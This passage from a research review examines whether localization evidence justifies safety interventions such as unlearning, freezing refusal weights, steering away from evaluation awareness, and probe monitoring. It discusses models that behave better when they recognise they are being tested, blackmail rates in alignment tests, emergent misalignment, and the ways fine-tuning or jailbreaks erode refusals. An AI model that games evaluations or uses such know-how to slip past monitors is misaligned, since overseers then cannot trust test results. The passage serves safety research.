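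Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. They don't dismiss causal tracing, because it identified the last subject token as important and ROME works better there on average. Their results are about choosing a layer and cover short factual prompts in two models of at most 6 billion parameters.

### Steering truthfulness from random heads

A similar question arises when researchers edit activations instead of weights. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) examined inference-time intervention, an existing method that makes a model more truthful by editing the activations of a few attention heads. They used Alpaca-7B, a 2023 model with 1,024 heads, and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions.

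The method trains a probe on each head's output to distinguish true answers from false ones, and selects the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. For each of these heads, it computes the average output on true answers minus the average on false answers. It then adds a multiple of this difference to the head's output as the model generates text.

Wang and Veitch scored the model's answers by multiplying their truthfulness rating by their informativeness rating, so the model couldn't do well by declining to answer. The selected heads did much better than 16 random sets of 16 heads (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). Steering the random heads often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. By the standards of most localization studies, this would be strong evidence that the 16 selected heads encode truthfulness.

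They then replaced the simple steering vector with one optimized by preference training, which adjusts a model to make the better of two answers more likely and the worse one less likely. They first trained a small update to the attention output weights in every layer and treated the result as the best any edit could achieve. Next, they limited the update to chosen heads.

| Where the edit writes | Simple steering | Optimized edit |
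|---|---|---|
| 16 heads chosen by probes | Better than random heads | About as good as tuning all heads |
| 16 random heads | Often no noticeable effect | Often just as good |
| One random head | Not tested | As good for 5 of the 24 heads tried |

None of the five heads that succeeded on their own had high probe accuracy. If the 24 heads are representative, about 200 of the model's 1,024 heads could each control truthfulness alone, although the sample is so small that the number could be anywhere from about 90 to 410. The other 19 heads fell short, so location still makes some difference when only one head is edited.

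The single-head edits are also less confined than they sound. The optimized edit adds

(a · o) × W b

to the residual stream, where o is the output of all 32 heads in the layer, W is the layer's output matrix, and a and b are learned. Wang and Veitch restrict only b to the chosen head. The edit therefore writes through one head but can set its strength by reading all 32. A random head might succeed partly because the edit can use information about truthfulness from its neighbours. This weakens the claim that a single head is enough, but it doesn't help the case for the 16 selected heads, because the random sets had the same advantage.

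### Why optimizing the edit changes the verdict

The simple comparison mixes up the location of an edit with its quality. A probe is accurate when the head's outputs on true and false answers are clearly separated. The steering vector is the difference between the head's average output on true answers and its average output on false ones. At heads with poor probes, this difference may be mostly noise, and the edit would then be bad whether or not the head could influence the answer.

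Suppose an answer becomes more truthful in proportion to how far a head pushes the residual stream in one useful direction. At head A, 80% of the steering vector's length lies along that direction, and at head B only 10% does. When both heads are steered with equal strength, A appears eight times as effective. But if each head can write a vector that is 90% along the useful direction, the best edit works equally well at both. The eightfold difference comes from the steering vectors used in the test, so it doesn't show that A is the better head to edit.

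A successful edit is evidence for a location only if it would be less likely to succeed elsewhere. If edits succeed as often at random heads as at the selected ones, success at the selected heads is not evidence that they are special. It does show that they are *sufficient for control*, but the model may not normally use them, as with the dormant neuron in the three-neuron network. If ablating them made the model less truthful, that would be evidence that it does use them.

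The experiment also doesn't show that truthfulness has no particular location, because random heads could control it even if the intact model relied on a small set of other heads. Wang and Veitch say that truthfulness "does not appear to be localizable", but the selected heads did have a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, which measure the probabilities a model gives to fixed answers. They suggest that these heads may have a special role in the model's knowledge but not in the text it generates, and caution that this isn't rigorous evidence either.

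One counterexample refutes the general rule that a successful edit establishes a location, but it doesn't show how often the rule fails. Truthfulness on TruthfulQA may be unusually easy to change from many places, since a more careful style of answering would help with many of the questions. A narrower ability might be changeable from fewer places. Hase and colleagues' results extend the concern to individual facts, but neither study tested a recent large model or a behaviour such as deception over many steps.

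### Editing where the model looks facts up

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argue that causal tracing identifies poor places to edit because it measures only effects on the output. For example, when a user asks a model which sport Honus Wagner played, MLP layers first add "baseball" to the representation of his name, and later components extract it and turn it into an answer. Tracing methods may favour the extraction step, which affects the output directly. But an edit there can leave "baseball" in the residual stream, so another kind of prompt might still elicit it.

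To find the lookup step for sports, they trained probes at each layer and chose the MLP layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. For CounterFact, where the answers don't fall into a few categories, they used path patching to find the MLPs that feed the extraction components. They then fine-tuned only the selected components in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. For comparison, they also fine-tuned other parts of the models, including components chosen by causal tracing or attribution patching, random components, random MLPs, all MLPs and the whole model. The tracing-based, lookup and random selections had the same number of parameters.

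The edits in the main experiment assigned a new, false sport to 16 or 64 athletes. All edits were trained on a sentence-completion prompt, but only edits to the lookup layers carried over well to multiple-choice questions, where they beat edits to other sets of components by more than 40% in accuracy. Choosing components by their effect on the output often worked no better than updating the whole model, which agrees with the findings of Hase and colleagues.

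The lookup edits were also harder to undo. Guo and colleagues retrained each edited model on the true sports of half the athletes, then tested it on the other half. Models edited with causal tracing recovered up to 63% of the forgotten information, compared with about 20% for lookup edits. The new sports had been assigned at random, so the second half's sports couldn't be inferred from the first half's.

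They also found that probes could still read the original sport from the early layers of most edited models, but much less well after lookup edits. This result is partly circular, because they had used similar probes to choose the lookup layers. The multiple-choice and retraining results don't have this problem.

The advantage depended on the task. When the researchers changed the sport of every basketball player, most selections did about equally well. The retraining test was informative only for edits to individual athletes, because the other edits were either too easy or too hard to reverse wherever they were made. Finding the lookup layers also took manual analysis and prior knowledge of how models recall facts. So the study is good evidence that some kinds of localization can improve an edit, but a researcher can't assume that a generic tracing score will.

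### Localized unlearning

Many recent unlearning methods first identify the weights that seem to hold the unwanted information, and then update only those.

*Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested three such methods on TOFU, a dataset of questions about invented authors. The researchers used each method to select 10% of the MLP neurons, then applied the same unlearning procedure to those neurons' output weights. Higher scores below mean a better trade-off between forgetting one set of authors and remembering the others.

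| Neurons updated | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | 0.582 |
| Chosen by activation | 0.522 | 0.542 |
| Chosen by gradient (MemFlex) | 0.491 | 0.508 |
| Chosen by weight attribution (WAGLE) | 0.525 | 0.517 |

Random neurons gave the best results in both models, though for Llama their lead over WAGLE was within the variation between random draws. The comparison may also slightly disadvantage MemFlex and WAGLE, because Lee and colleagues adapted them to select whole neurons instead of the units they were designed to select.

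These methods might have failed because they found the wrong neurons. To rule this out, Lee and colleagues controlled where the model stored the information. They first trained it on the authors it should remember, then taught it the other authors while updating only a random 10% of the neurons' output weights. They then ran unlearning on either that 10% or a different 10%.

Knowing the correct region made no clear difference to unlearning. Across four unlearning methods, two models and two measures, all 16 comparisons had p-values above 0.3. Each setting had only five runs, so a small benefit could have gone undetected, but the correct region did better in just 9 of the 16 comparisons, about what chance would give.

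The researchers also tried a more direct target, training each layer's MLP output to match that of a model that had never learned about the authors. The wrong region could be trained to match these outputs about as well as the right one. Many sets of weights seem able to produce the desired outputs.

### Suppressing information or removing it

Lee and colleagues measured how well a model forgot, while Guo and colleagues also tested how robust the forgetting was. Both results can be right, as a small invented model shows. Weight s stores a fact and adds 2 to the answer's score whenever the subject appears. Weight r responds only to the standard wording of the question and starts at 0.

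| Edit | s | r | Score, standard wording | Score, other wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| At the stored fact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Elsewhere | 2 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

Both edits appear to work perfectly on the standard wording, but the second cancels the fact without removing it. The fact returns under another wording, and it would also return if later training set r back to 0. An edit outside the storage site need not be this fragile, since r could have responded to all wordings.

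Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, identified parameter vectors that encode particular concepts in two language models. They found that existing unlearning methods mostly suppressed the concepts in the output while barely changing these vectors. Directly ablating the vectors removed the knowledge and made the models less vulnerable to adversarial prompts.

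Boglioni and colleagues could test this more directly because they had planted the data and knew which weights held each fictional person's details. They scored each unlearning method by how well its weight changes distinguished the planted weights from the rest, where 0.5 is chance. The best ordinary method, SimNPO, scored only 0.515 when used to make the 1-billion-parameter model forget email addresses. Yet the model's answers then revealed almost as little as they did after an "oracle" method, which was given the locations of the planted weights and scored 0.915.

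The difference appeared when Boglioni and colleagues tried to recover the information. They fine-tuned each model on other people's details and asked for the forgotten ones up to 200 times. For email addresses, the oracle leaked the fewest profiles. But for numerical details such as phone numbers, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as the oracle did, and another ordinary method leaked no phone numbers in the 7-billion-parameter model.

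The oracle's advantage may not come entirely from which weights it changed. It also used a different training objective from SimNPO and could change only about 15% of the eligible weights. The main comparison doesn't include the oracle's objective applied to a random 15%, so we can't tell how much of the benefit comes from choosing the right weights and how much from changing fewer of them.

*Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) uses activation patching on 128 contrastive prompts to choose which parts of a model to edit. It reports that its method delays the return of an unlearned capability, even when an attacker can fine-tune on examples of that capability. Because the method also estimates which directions to change and repeatedly hardens the edit against recovery, the delay is evidence for the method as a whole, not for the patching step alone.

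### Choosing weights by what the edit would do

To change a model, a researcher could rank weights by the predicted effect of changing them instead of by where the information is stored. Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue for this in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, using 36 invented facts that they had stored in known parts of a model. Their localization score identified the right part almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.981. But the part that stored a fact was the better place to unlearn it in only 17 of the 36 cases. Unlearning through low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on to the weights, gave the better result for 35 of the facts, almost regardless of where they were stored.

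Their alternative estimates, for each group of weights, what the planned update would do:

score = (predicted forgetting − predicted damage) / predicted general disturbance

Negative damage counts as zero, and a small constant keeps the denominator above zero. Suppose group A has predicted forgetting of 0.6 and damage of 0.5, while group B has 0.4 and 0.1, and both have a disturbance of 0.2. A responds more strongly to the unlearning update, but it scores 0.5 and B scores 1.5.

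The best group also depends on the unlearning objective. On a version of TOFU, the sets of weights chosen for two closely related objectives had a Jaccard overlap of only about 0.14. Qian and colleagues' full method, which can also revise the selection partway through, beat ten other ways of selecting weights in 19 of 20 comparisons, although several margins were close to zero. With a third objective, on the data from Boglioni and colleagues, some simpler selections still did better. Even a score designed to predict the effect of an edit is therefore only a rough guide, because it predicts the effect of a small first step and unlearning takes many steps.

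Side effects may also depend less on where information is stored than on what other information shares its representation. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six small models on Wikipedia, varying how much of the training, from none to all, directed biology articles towards a reserved set of heads and neurons. They then used three methods to unlearn biology, without specifying the reserved components. For the same amount of forgetting, the models that kept biology most separate had about a quarter as much damage to other knowledge under two of the methods. Under the third, the damage was about 1.3 times lower, a difference within the margin of error.

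Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training method may have changed other properties of the models. The method also concentrated biology knowledge in particular components, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of location from the effect of shared representation. Because the separation has to happen during training, the result is of little help to a developer whose model has already mixed the two kinds of knowledge.

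## What do localization claims license for safety interventions?

The claim a developer must establish depends on the intervention. A monitor only has to read information reliably, while steering has to change behaviour more than steering along unrelated directions does. Freezing weights works only if the behaviour survives changes in the rest of the model. None of these uses requires a behaviour to have a single location, although some statements in safety audits assume that it has one. The evidence is promising for some monitors and steering tests, mixed for freezing, and poor for the idea that safe behaviour is located in one fixed set of weights.

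Zhang and colleagues describe localization as diagnosis and steering as the intervention that follows. A localization result that is strong enough to justify one intervention may be too weak to justify another.

### Freezing weights during fine-tuning

Companies often fine-tune a finished model on their own data, for example to improve its mathematics. This can make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when the new data are harmless. If developers knew which weights the refusals depended on, they could freeze those weights during fine-tuning.

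Ablation can't show that this will work. It changes one component and leaves the other weights alone, while freezing does the opposite. Suppose a model refuses a request whenever this score is positive:

refusal score = a × b − c

Here a is a "safety weight" that a researcher has located, b helps the model recognize harmful requests, and c favours giving an answer.

| Situation | a | b | c | Score | Refuses? |
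|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | Yes |
| a ablated | 0 | 2 | 1 | −1 | No |
| a frozen, b changes in training | 2 | 0.25 | 1 | −0.5 | No |
| a frozen, c changes in training | 2 | 2 | 5 | −1 | No |

The ablation correctly shows that component *a* is necessary for refusal, but freezing *a* doesn't protect the refusal. To find out whether freezing works, a researcher has to fine-tune the model and test it afterwards.

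### Ten searches for a safety region

Many proposals for freezing parameters assume that a model has a "safety region", a set of parameters that directly controls its safety behaviour. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, set three criteria: changing the region should change safety behaviour, other abilities should stay intact, and different datasets should identify the same region. Earlier studies had mostly checked the first two, so Li and colleagues tested the third on four published approaches.

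- SNIP and Wanda, which the study counts as one approach, score individual weights by their estimated effect on the loss or on a layer's output when the model refuses harmful requests.
- SafeNeuron scores rows and columns of the weight matrices by how much the model's internal representation changes without them. It keeps those that score highly on every harmful request.
- NLSR uses LoRA to make the model safer, compresses the added weights, and keeps the largest of them.
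- SafeLayer looks for consecutive layers where the model begins to treat harmful and harmless requests differently. It then scales the weights of those layers and counts refusals of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process.

For the first three approaches, Li and colleagues ran the search with ten datasets of harmful requests, one from the original study and nine from a larger collection. They measured overlap by dividing the number of components in all ten resulting regions by the number in at least one. They also repeated the search with ordinary instructions and removed the components it selected, to see how much the remaining, more safety-specific parts overlapped. The ranges below cover different models and cut-offs.

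| Method | Overlap of ten regions | Overlap without general-ability components |
|---|---|---|
| SNIP | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |
| SafeLayer | No region identified | – |

The score of 0.01 comes from one Mistral model. NLSR's other two scores were 0.39 and 0.45.

Li and colleagues replicated half of the SafeLayer result. With all ten sets of harmful requests, the model's representations of harmful and harmless requests began to diverge in the middle layers. But they couldn't reproduce the published refusal counts or find the same boundary with three different sets of harmless questions. In Llama 2, the effect of scaling peaked at several layers between 16 and 29.

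The counts may have differed because the original code for counting refusals wasn't available. But Li and colleagues scored all three datasets the same way, so the missing code can't explain why the boundary moved between them. The representational claim therefore held up better than the causal one.

### How low is an overlap of 0.29?

Li and colleagues conclude that current methods don't identify a stable region that is independent of the dataset. The scores support this, but they make the regions look more different than comparing them two at a time would.

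Suppose ten searches each select 100 units. All ten sets share 60 units, and the other 40 in each set appear in no other set.

- Any two sets have an overlap of 60 / (60 + 40 + 40), or 0.43.
- All ten have a joint overlap of 60 / (60 + 10 × 40), or 0.13.

The core is the same in both calculations, but the joint score is lower because every extra set adds 40 units to the denominator. So a joint score for ten regions can't be compared with the overlap between two circuits.

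In one published result, SNIP selected the top 1% of weights in Llama-2-7B, and the ten regions had a joint overlap of 0.29. If the regions are equal in size, the weights shared by all ten could make up between 31% and 80% of each region. The share is 31% if every other selected weight appears in nine regions, and 80% if every other selected weight appears in only one. Ten random selections of 1% would almost certainly have no weight in common, so the searches are finding something consistent.

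Much of what they find consistently seems to serve general abilities. Suppose 40 of the 60 core units in the example also matter for ordinary instructions. Removing them leaves a core of 20, and the joint overlap falls from 0.13 to 20 / 420, or 0.05. The real scores fell similarly. Li and colleagues also cite *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025), which found that the weight directions created by safety training amplified safe behaviour and general usefulness equally.

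The source of the data also made a large difference to which region was identified. With SafeNeuron on Llama-3-8B, after general-ability components were removed, adding the last of the nine similar datasets lowered the overlap between regions by only 3.3%, while adding the original study's dataset last lowered it by 23.7%.

Li and colleagues then built datasets that each covered one kind of harm, such as cybercrime or drugs. For SNIP and Wanda, datasets with more similar content gave more similar regions, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.77. These correlations come from only ten pairs of categories, and some weren't statistically significant. For SafeNeuron, the correlations were only 0.12 to 0.28.

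### Does freezing need a unique region?

Freezing doesn't require a unique region. If two separate sets of weights can each sustain refusals, freezing either one could be enough, so low overlap would be harmless.

If different regions protected against different harms, freezing the region found with cybercrime requests might leave refusals about drugs unprotected. A developer would then have to freeze all the regions, which in the ten-set example means 460 units instead of 100, so less of the model can still be trained.

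Overlap scores can't distinguish these cases. A better test would be to freeze the region found with one kind of harm, fine-tune the model, and test whether it still refuses requests involving other kinds. Li and colleagues measured only where the regions were, and they say their findings don't overturn the evidence that the methods work in particular settings.

Direct tests of freezing have produced conflicting results. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024), freezing neurons identified as critical for safety preserved refusals only when the fine-tuning data had ten examples and more than half of those neurons were frozen. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) describes freezing in later work as effective at maintaining baseline safety but limiting what the model can learn.

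Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, provide some of the most detailed evidence. They took a version of Llama-2-7B that had learned to refuse harmful requests, froze the weights they scored as most relevant to safety, and fine-tuned the rest on a new task. They then measured the share of harmful requests that the model didn't refuse, averaged over plain requests and three types of jailbreak.

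| Weights frozen | Harmful requests not refused |
|---|---|
| None | 53.8% |
| 10% | 34.0% |
| 30% | 21.4% |
| 50% | 18.4% |

Freezing clearly helped, but the experiment doesn't show that the choice of weights mattered. Freezing half of any model's weights limits how far fine-tuning can change it, and the experiment had no control that froze an equal number of randomly chosen weights.

Freezing weights during fine-tuning can leave accuracy on the new task only slightly lower. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on mathematics, freezing the highest-scoring weights lowered the share of requests the model did not refuse from 20.8% to 9.2%. Accuracy in mathematics fell only from 41.2% to 40.4%.

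Freezing safety neurons with SN-Tune gave much worse results, leaving all six models in the main comparisons less safe than ordinary fine-tuning did. Llama-3.1-8B failed to refuse 54.4% of harmful requests after SN-Tune, compared with 9.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. SN-Tune selects neurons containing at most 1% of the parameters, and freezing so few seems unlikely to cause such a large increase. Some other difference in training probably contributed, so these results are weak evidence against freezing in general.

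Kim and colleagues argue that individual weights are the wrong unit. Their method, WSR-Tune, first finds the directions in which a layer's inputs vary most on examples of refusals. It then expresses the weights in coordinates based on those directions, so that each coordinate combines many original weights, and freezes the coordinates that matter most for refusal. On the mathematics task, this lowered the share of unrefused requests to 6.9%, with 39.0% accuracy.

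They also checked whether the frozen parts were specific to safety, using examples that had not been used to choose them. In the original coordinates, the frozen part covered 32% of the activation energy (the summed squares of the activations) on safety examples and 29% on mathematics problems, so the supposed safety weights were almost as involved in mathematics. In the new coordinates, the frozen part covered 53% and 36%.

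It is less clear that freezing produced the improvement. Results were nearly the same with 1% of the new coordinates frozen (6.8%) as with 10% (6.9%). The optimizer Kim and colleagues used adjusts the step size for each coordinate separately, so training in new coordinates could produce a different model even with nothing frozen. A run in the new coordinates without freezing would show how much of the gain comes from freezing and how much from the change of coordinates.

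Localization may also fail to show the direction of an effect. *SLDR* (2026) points out that earlier measures identify layers as important for safety but don't show whether strengthening them makes the model refuse more or less. Its own measure separates the two kinds of layer, and it uses both kinds to restore safety after fine-tuning.

Developers can also try to preserve safety without locating anything. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) penalizes the model during fine-tuning when its confidence in certain safety-related output tokens departs from the original model's. Developers who only want to preserve refusals can run the same tests on this method and on freezing. Some studies have used localization to weaken safeguards, so publishing the detailed locations of safeguards carries a risk.

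### Steering away from evaluation awareness

Developers test models for misconduct before releasing them, but a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in normal use. Laboratories have therefore tried to suppress the model's internal representation of being tested. They usually steer the model with a vector computed by subtracting its activations on "test" text from its activations on "real" text.

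Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes safety tests of the model, which Anthropic released in September 2025. Hua reports in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that sparse autoencoder features related to evaluations became more active during post-training. Before the release, Anthropic's researchers steered the model along such features and along differences between contrasting statements, such as whether a scenario was fictional or real. The model then mentioned less often that it was being tested, and sometimes gave more misaligned responses.

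The vectors varied in their effects. A summary of *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* reports that the unsteered model gave no misaligned responses but mentioned being evaluated in over 80% of cases. One vector eliminated these mentions without changing the rate of misaligned responses, while another raised that rate to 8%.

The 8% could mean that the model had been behaving well because it recognized the tests. But the vector might also have pushed the model directly towards misconduct, or disturbed it in some other way. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to know how unrelated vectors affect the model's behaviour.

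The Model Transparency Team at the UK's AI Security Institute tested steering vectors on GLM-5, an open-weight model, following the approach in an Anthropic system card. Smith reports in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests* that the team used a scenario in which the model could commit blackmail. One control vector, derived from two sentences about a woman placing a book on the top or bottom shelf, changed the rate of blackmail about as much as a vector designed to suppress evaluation awareness.

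General damage to the model is unlikely to explain the results, because steering towards "bottom shelf" typically led to blackmail, while steering towards "top shelf" led to frequent remarks about being tested and no blackmail. The team also monitored mathematics and tool-use scores to make sure that steering hadn't badly impaired the model. The book vector may have happened to overlap with directions related to evaluation, and steering at every layer at once may have magnified a small overlap. The team believes Anthropic's experiments probably did reveal real evaluation gaming, but recommends caution about safety claims based on steering.

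One control vector is too few to show whether the evaluation vector's effect is specific. A researcher could compare the evaluation vector with many unrelated vectors of equal length, using the same test as for probes on random networks. If 3 of 19 controls had at least as large an effect as the evaluation vector, p would be (3 + 1)/(19 + 1), or 0.2, which is weak evidence that the effect is specific.

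A random vector can be an easier control to beat than a contrast between two real sentences. In a reader's replication published with *Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment*, a model scored 19 for power-seeking without steering, 33 with the original vector and 24 with a random one. When the reader split the contrast into parts, the part about the evaluator raised the score to 42, and the part about the grading criterion lowered it to 13. This illustrates how a single contrast can combine two opposite effects, though the reader calls the work rushed.

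A stronger test uses a model whose behaviour outside tests is already known. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* describes a model trained on documents stating that it used type hints (a kind of annotation in Python code) during evaluation but not deployment. Adding a steering vector during evaluation made the model act as it did when deployed. This is good evidence that steering can recover deployment behaviour. It is less clear that steering would work for misconduct learned in ordinary training, which may be much more complex than a habit of annotating code.

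Results may not carry over between models either. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) steered several open models towards and away from test awareness and found that the effect on safety behaviour varied by model. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) had concluded that steering needed more work to produce the desired behaviour reliably.

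*Avoiding steering awareness by optimizing steering* reports that models can also detect that something has disturbed their activations without identifying the concept involved, and that random vectors can trigger the same response. A vector meant to hide a test could therefore give the model another cue that it is being tested.

Anthropic has continued to use this approach. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes how the company's researchers look for unspoken signs of evaluation awareness in a later model's activations, then test whether suppressing them changes the model's behaviour.

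### Tracing misaligned answers to features

OpenAI has used sparse autoencoders to study emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad answer makes it misbehave more broadly. In 2025, the company reported a "misaligned persona" feature in GPT-4o. It had looked for the features whose activity differed most before and after the problematic training, then tested those features by steering.

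Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, point out that the features with the largest differences may not cause the behaviour. Contrast localizers have the same weakness. The paper's alternative is to apply attribution to a single model.

1. Sample a misaligned answer and an acceptable answer to the same prompt.
2. For each feature, estimate how much less likely each answer would be if the feature's signal in the prompt were at its average level.
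3. Subtract the estimate for the acceptable answer from the estimate for the misaligned one, and average over many pairs of answers.
4. Steer with the 100 highest-scoring features, and have another model (GPT-5) grade the new answers.

The second step is attribution patching with the feature's average signal as the replacement value. It multiplies the change in the signal by the gradient of the answer's loss (the loss is higher for less likely answers) and averages the result over the prompt's tokens.

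Suppose a feature's signal is 3 and its average is 1. If the gradient along the feature is −0.4 for the misaligned answer and 0.1 for the acceptable one, the attributions are 0.8 and −0.2, which differ by 1.0. Both answers follow the same prompt, so the activations are identical. The whole difference therefore comes from the gradients.

Researchers used attribution to select features in a model trained to give inaccurate health information, using 35 pairs of answers, and in a model that sometimes validated users' beliefs inappropriately, using 148 pairs. In both cases, many of the selected features changed the behaviour by more than random features usually did. More of them had an effect than among the 100 features whose activity differed most between models, and their average effect was larger. Testing the features on newly generated answers matters because attribution gives only a linear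 estimate of their effects.

The same feature ranked first in both models. Strengthening it in models without the problems increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature because it was most active on political argument and emotionally charged commentary, and steering with it produced aggressive, inflammatory text.

This makes the feature a useful lead for a developer who wants to understand or reduce either problem. Calling it *the* misalignment feature would be misleading, since it is involved in at least two behaviours and also responds to ordinary political writing. Suppressing it might make a model worse at discussing politics, and the published tests don't report side effects of this kind.

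OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* identifies several other features that had become less active in misaligned models and could restore good behaviour when strengthened. Many of the most effective ones did little to misalign the original model when weakened. A feature can therefore be a good place to intervene even if its loss is not enough to cause misalignment.

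Anthropic's *Persona vectors* similarly claims that certain patterns of activity control a model's character traits. If steering with a pattern reliably changes a trait, that is evidence that the pattern has a causal effect on it. Showing that no other pattern controls the trait would take much more evidence.

### Monitoring a component

Monitoring requires the weakest localization claim, because a probe can be useful even if the model never uses the information the probe detects. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) trained linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B with contrasting datasets and tested whether the probes generalized to several other datasets. It proposes that auditors use such probes to create more realistic tests.

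An auditor using a probe to decide which prompts to rewrite may not need to know whether it detects a belief about being tested or merely the typical style of a benchmark, since the prompts can be rewritten in either case. But the probe isn't enough to show that a model behaves well *because* it recognizes tests. Showing that requires an intervention with proper controls.

The probe also has to work when the problem is as rare as it is in real use. Suppose 1 in 1,000 conversations involves the problem, and a probe catches 95% of these while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. Among 100,000 conversations, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 999, so only about 9% of its alarms would be right. That may be acceptable if an alarm leads to a second check, but not if it automatically blocks a user. A test set with equal numbers of both kinds of conversation would not reveal this, because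 about 99% of the alarms would be right.

### Citing a location in an audit

An audit can report the result of an intervention without claiming to have found the whole mechanism. For example, it might report that a particular vector at a particular strength raised misaligned responses from 0% to 8% on a named set of tests. Readers can check this claim and compare the result with controls.

An auditor needs much more evidence to claim that a model refuses harmful requests *because of* certain weights, or that protecting those weights makes it safe. The auditor would need to show that other datasets and other reasonable settings lead to the same conclusion. Li and colleagues' results give little reason to expect such agreement for safety regions, and Mahale found that statements written for regulators changed with the analyst's settings.

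If suppressing evaluation awareness doesn't change a model's behaviour, the model may be well behaved, the vector may have removed only the model's remarks about testing, or backup components may have preserved its recognition that it is being tested. Before treating the result as reassuring, an auditor should show that the same method can reveal bad behaviour in a model known to hide it.

The table lists the claim that each use needs. All four also need results that hold on new data.

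| Use | Claim needed | Unique location? | Supporting evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing weights | The behaviour survives training of the other weights (stronger than an editable claim) | No | Safer after fine-tuning than with equally many random weights frozen, including on harms not used to select the weights |
| Steering or suppressing | Causal | No | A larger effect than many unrelated vectors of equal length, with acceptable side effects |
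| Monitoring | Readable | No | Few missed cases and false alarms at realistic rates, and better results than a classifier that sees only the text |
| Auditing: a measured effect | Causal, for the stated tests | No | Published controls, strengths and failures, and a successful replication |
| Auditing: the mechanism responsible | Causal, and complete | Yes, if the audit rules out alternatives | Agreement across data, methods and analysts, and tests for backups |

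### Judging an intervention by its results

A developer might reply that an intervention only has to work, so if freezing certain weights preserves refusals, it may not matter whether those weights form a real safety region. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* examines a pragmatic approach of this kind, which uses proxy tasks to direct research. Its example is the Sonnet 4.5 assessment, in which steering exposed a problem that ordinary tests had missed.

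This is a good argument for interventions whose results developers can observe directly. A developer can fine-tune a model with and without frozen weights, test both versions, and use the safer one. A false theory about why it is safer does no harm as long as the tests resemble the conditions of use.

Tests of an intervention cover only the conditions they sample. If an intervention produces no failures in 200 independent tests, the failure rate for prompts of the same kind is probably below 1.5% (at 95% confidence). That figure doesn't extend to another language, a week-long task, or the same model after further training. A correct account of the mechanism could help predict what happens in those cases, but without one the developer has to test again.

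The pragmatic argument is weaker when steering is part of the measurement. Developers suppress evaluation awareness to estimate how a model would behave outside a test, so the test can't show whether that estimate is right. A rise in misconduct from 0% to 8% is informative only if the steering vector removed the model's recognition of the test without itself causing misconduct. Models with known deployment behaviour offer one check, and comparison with carefully monitored real use could offer another.
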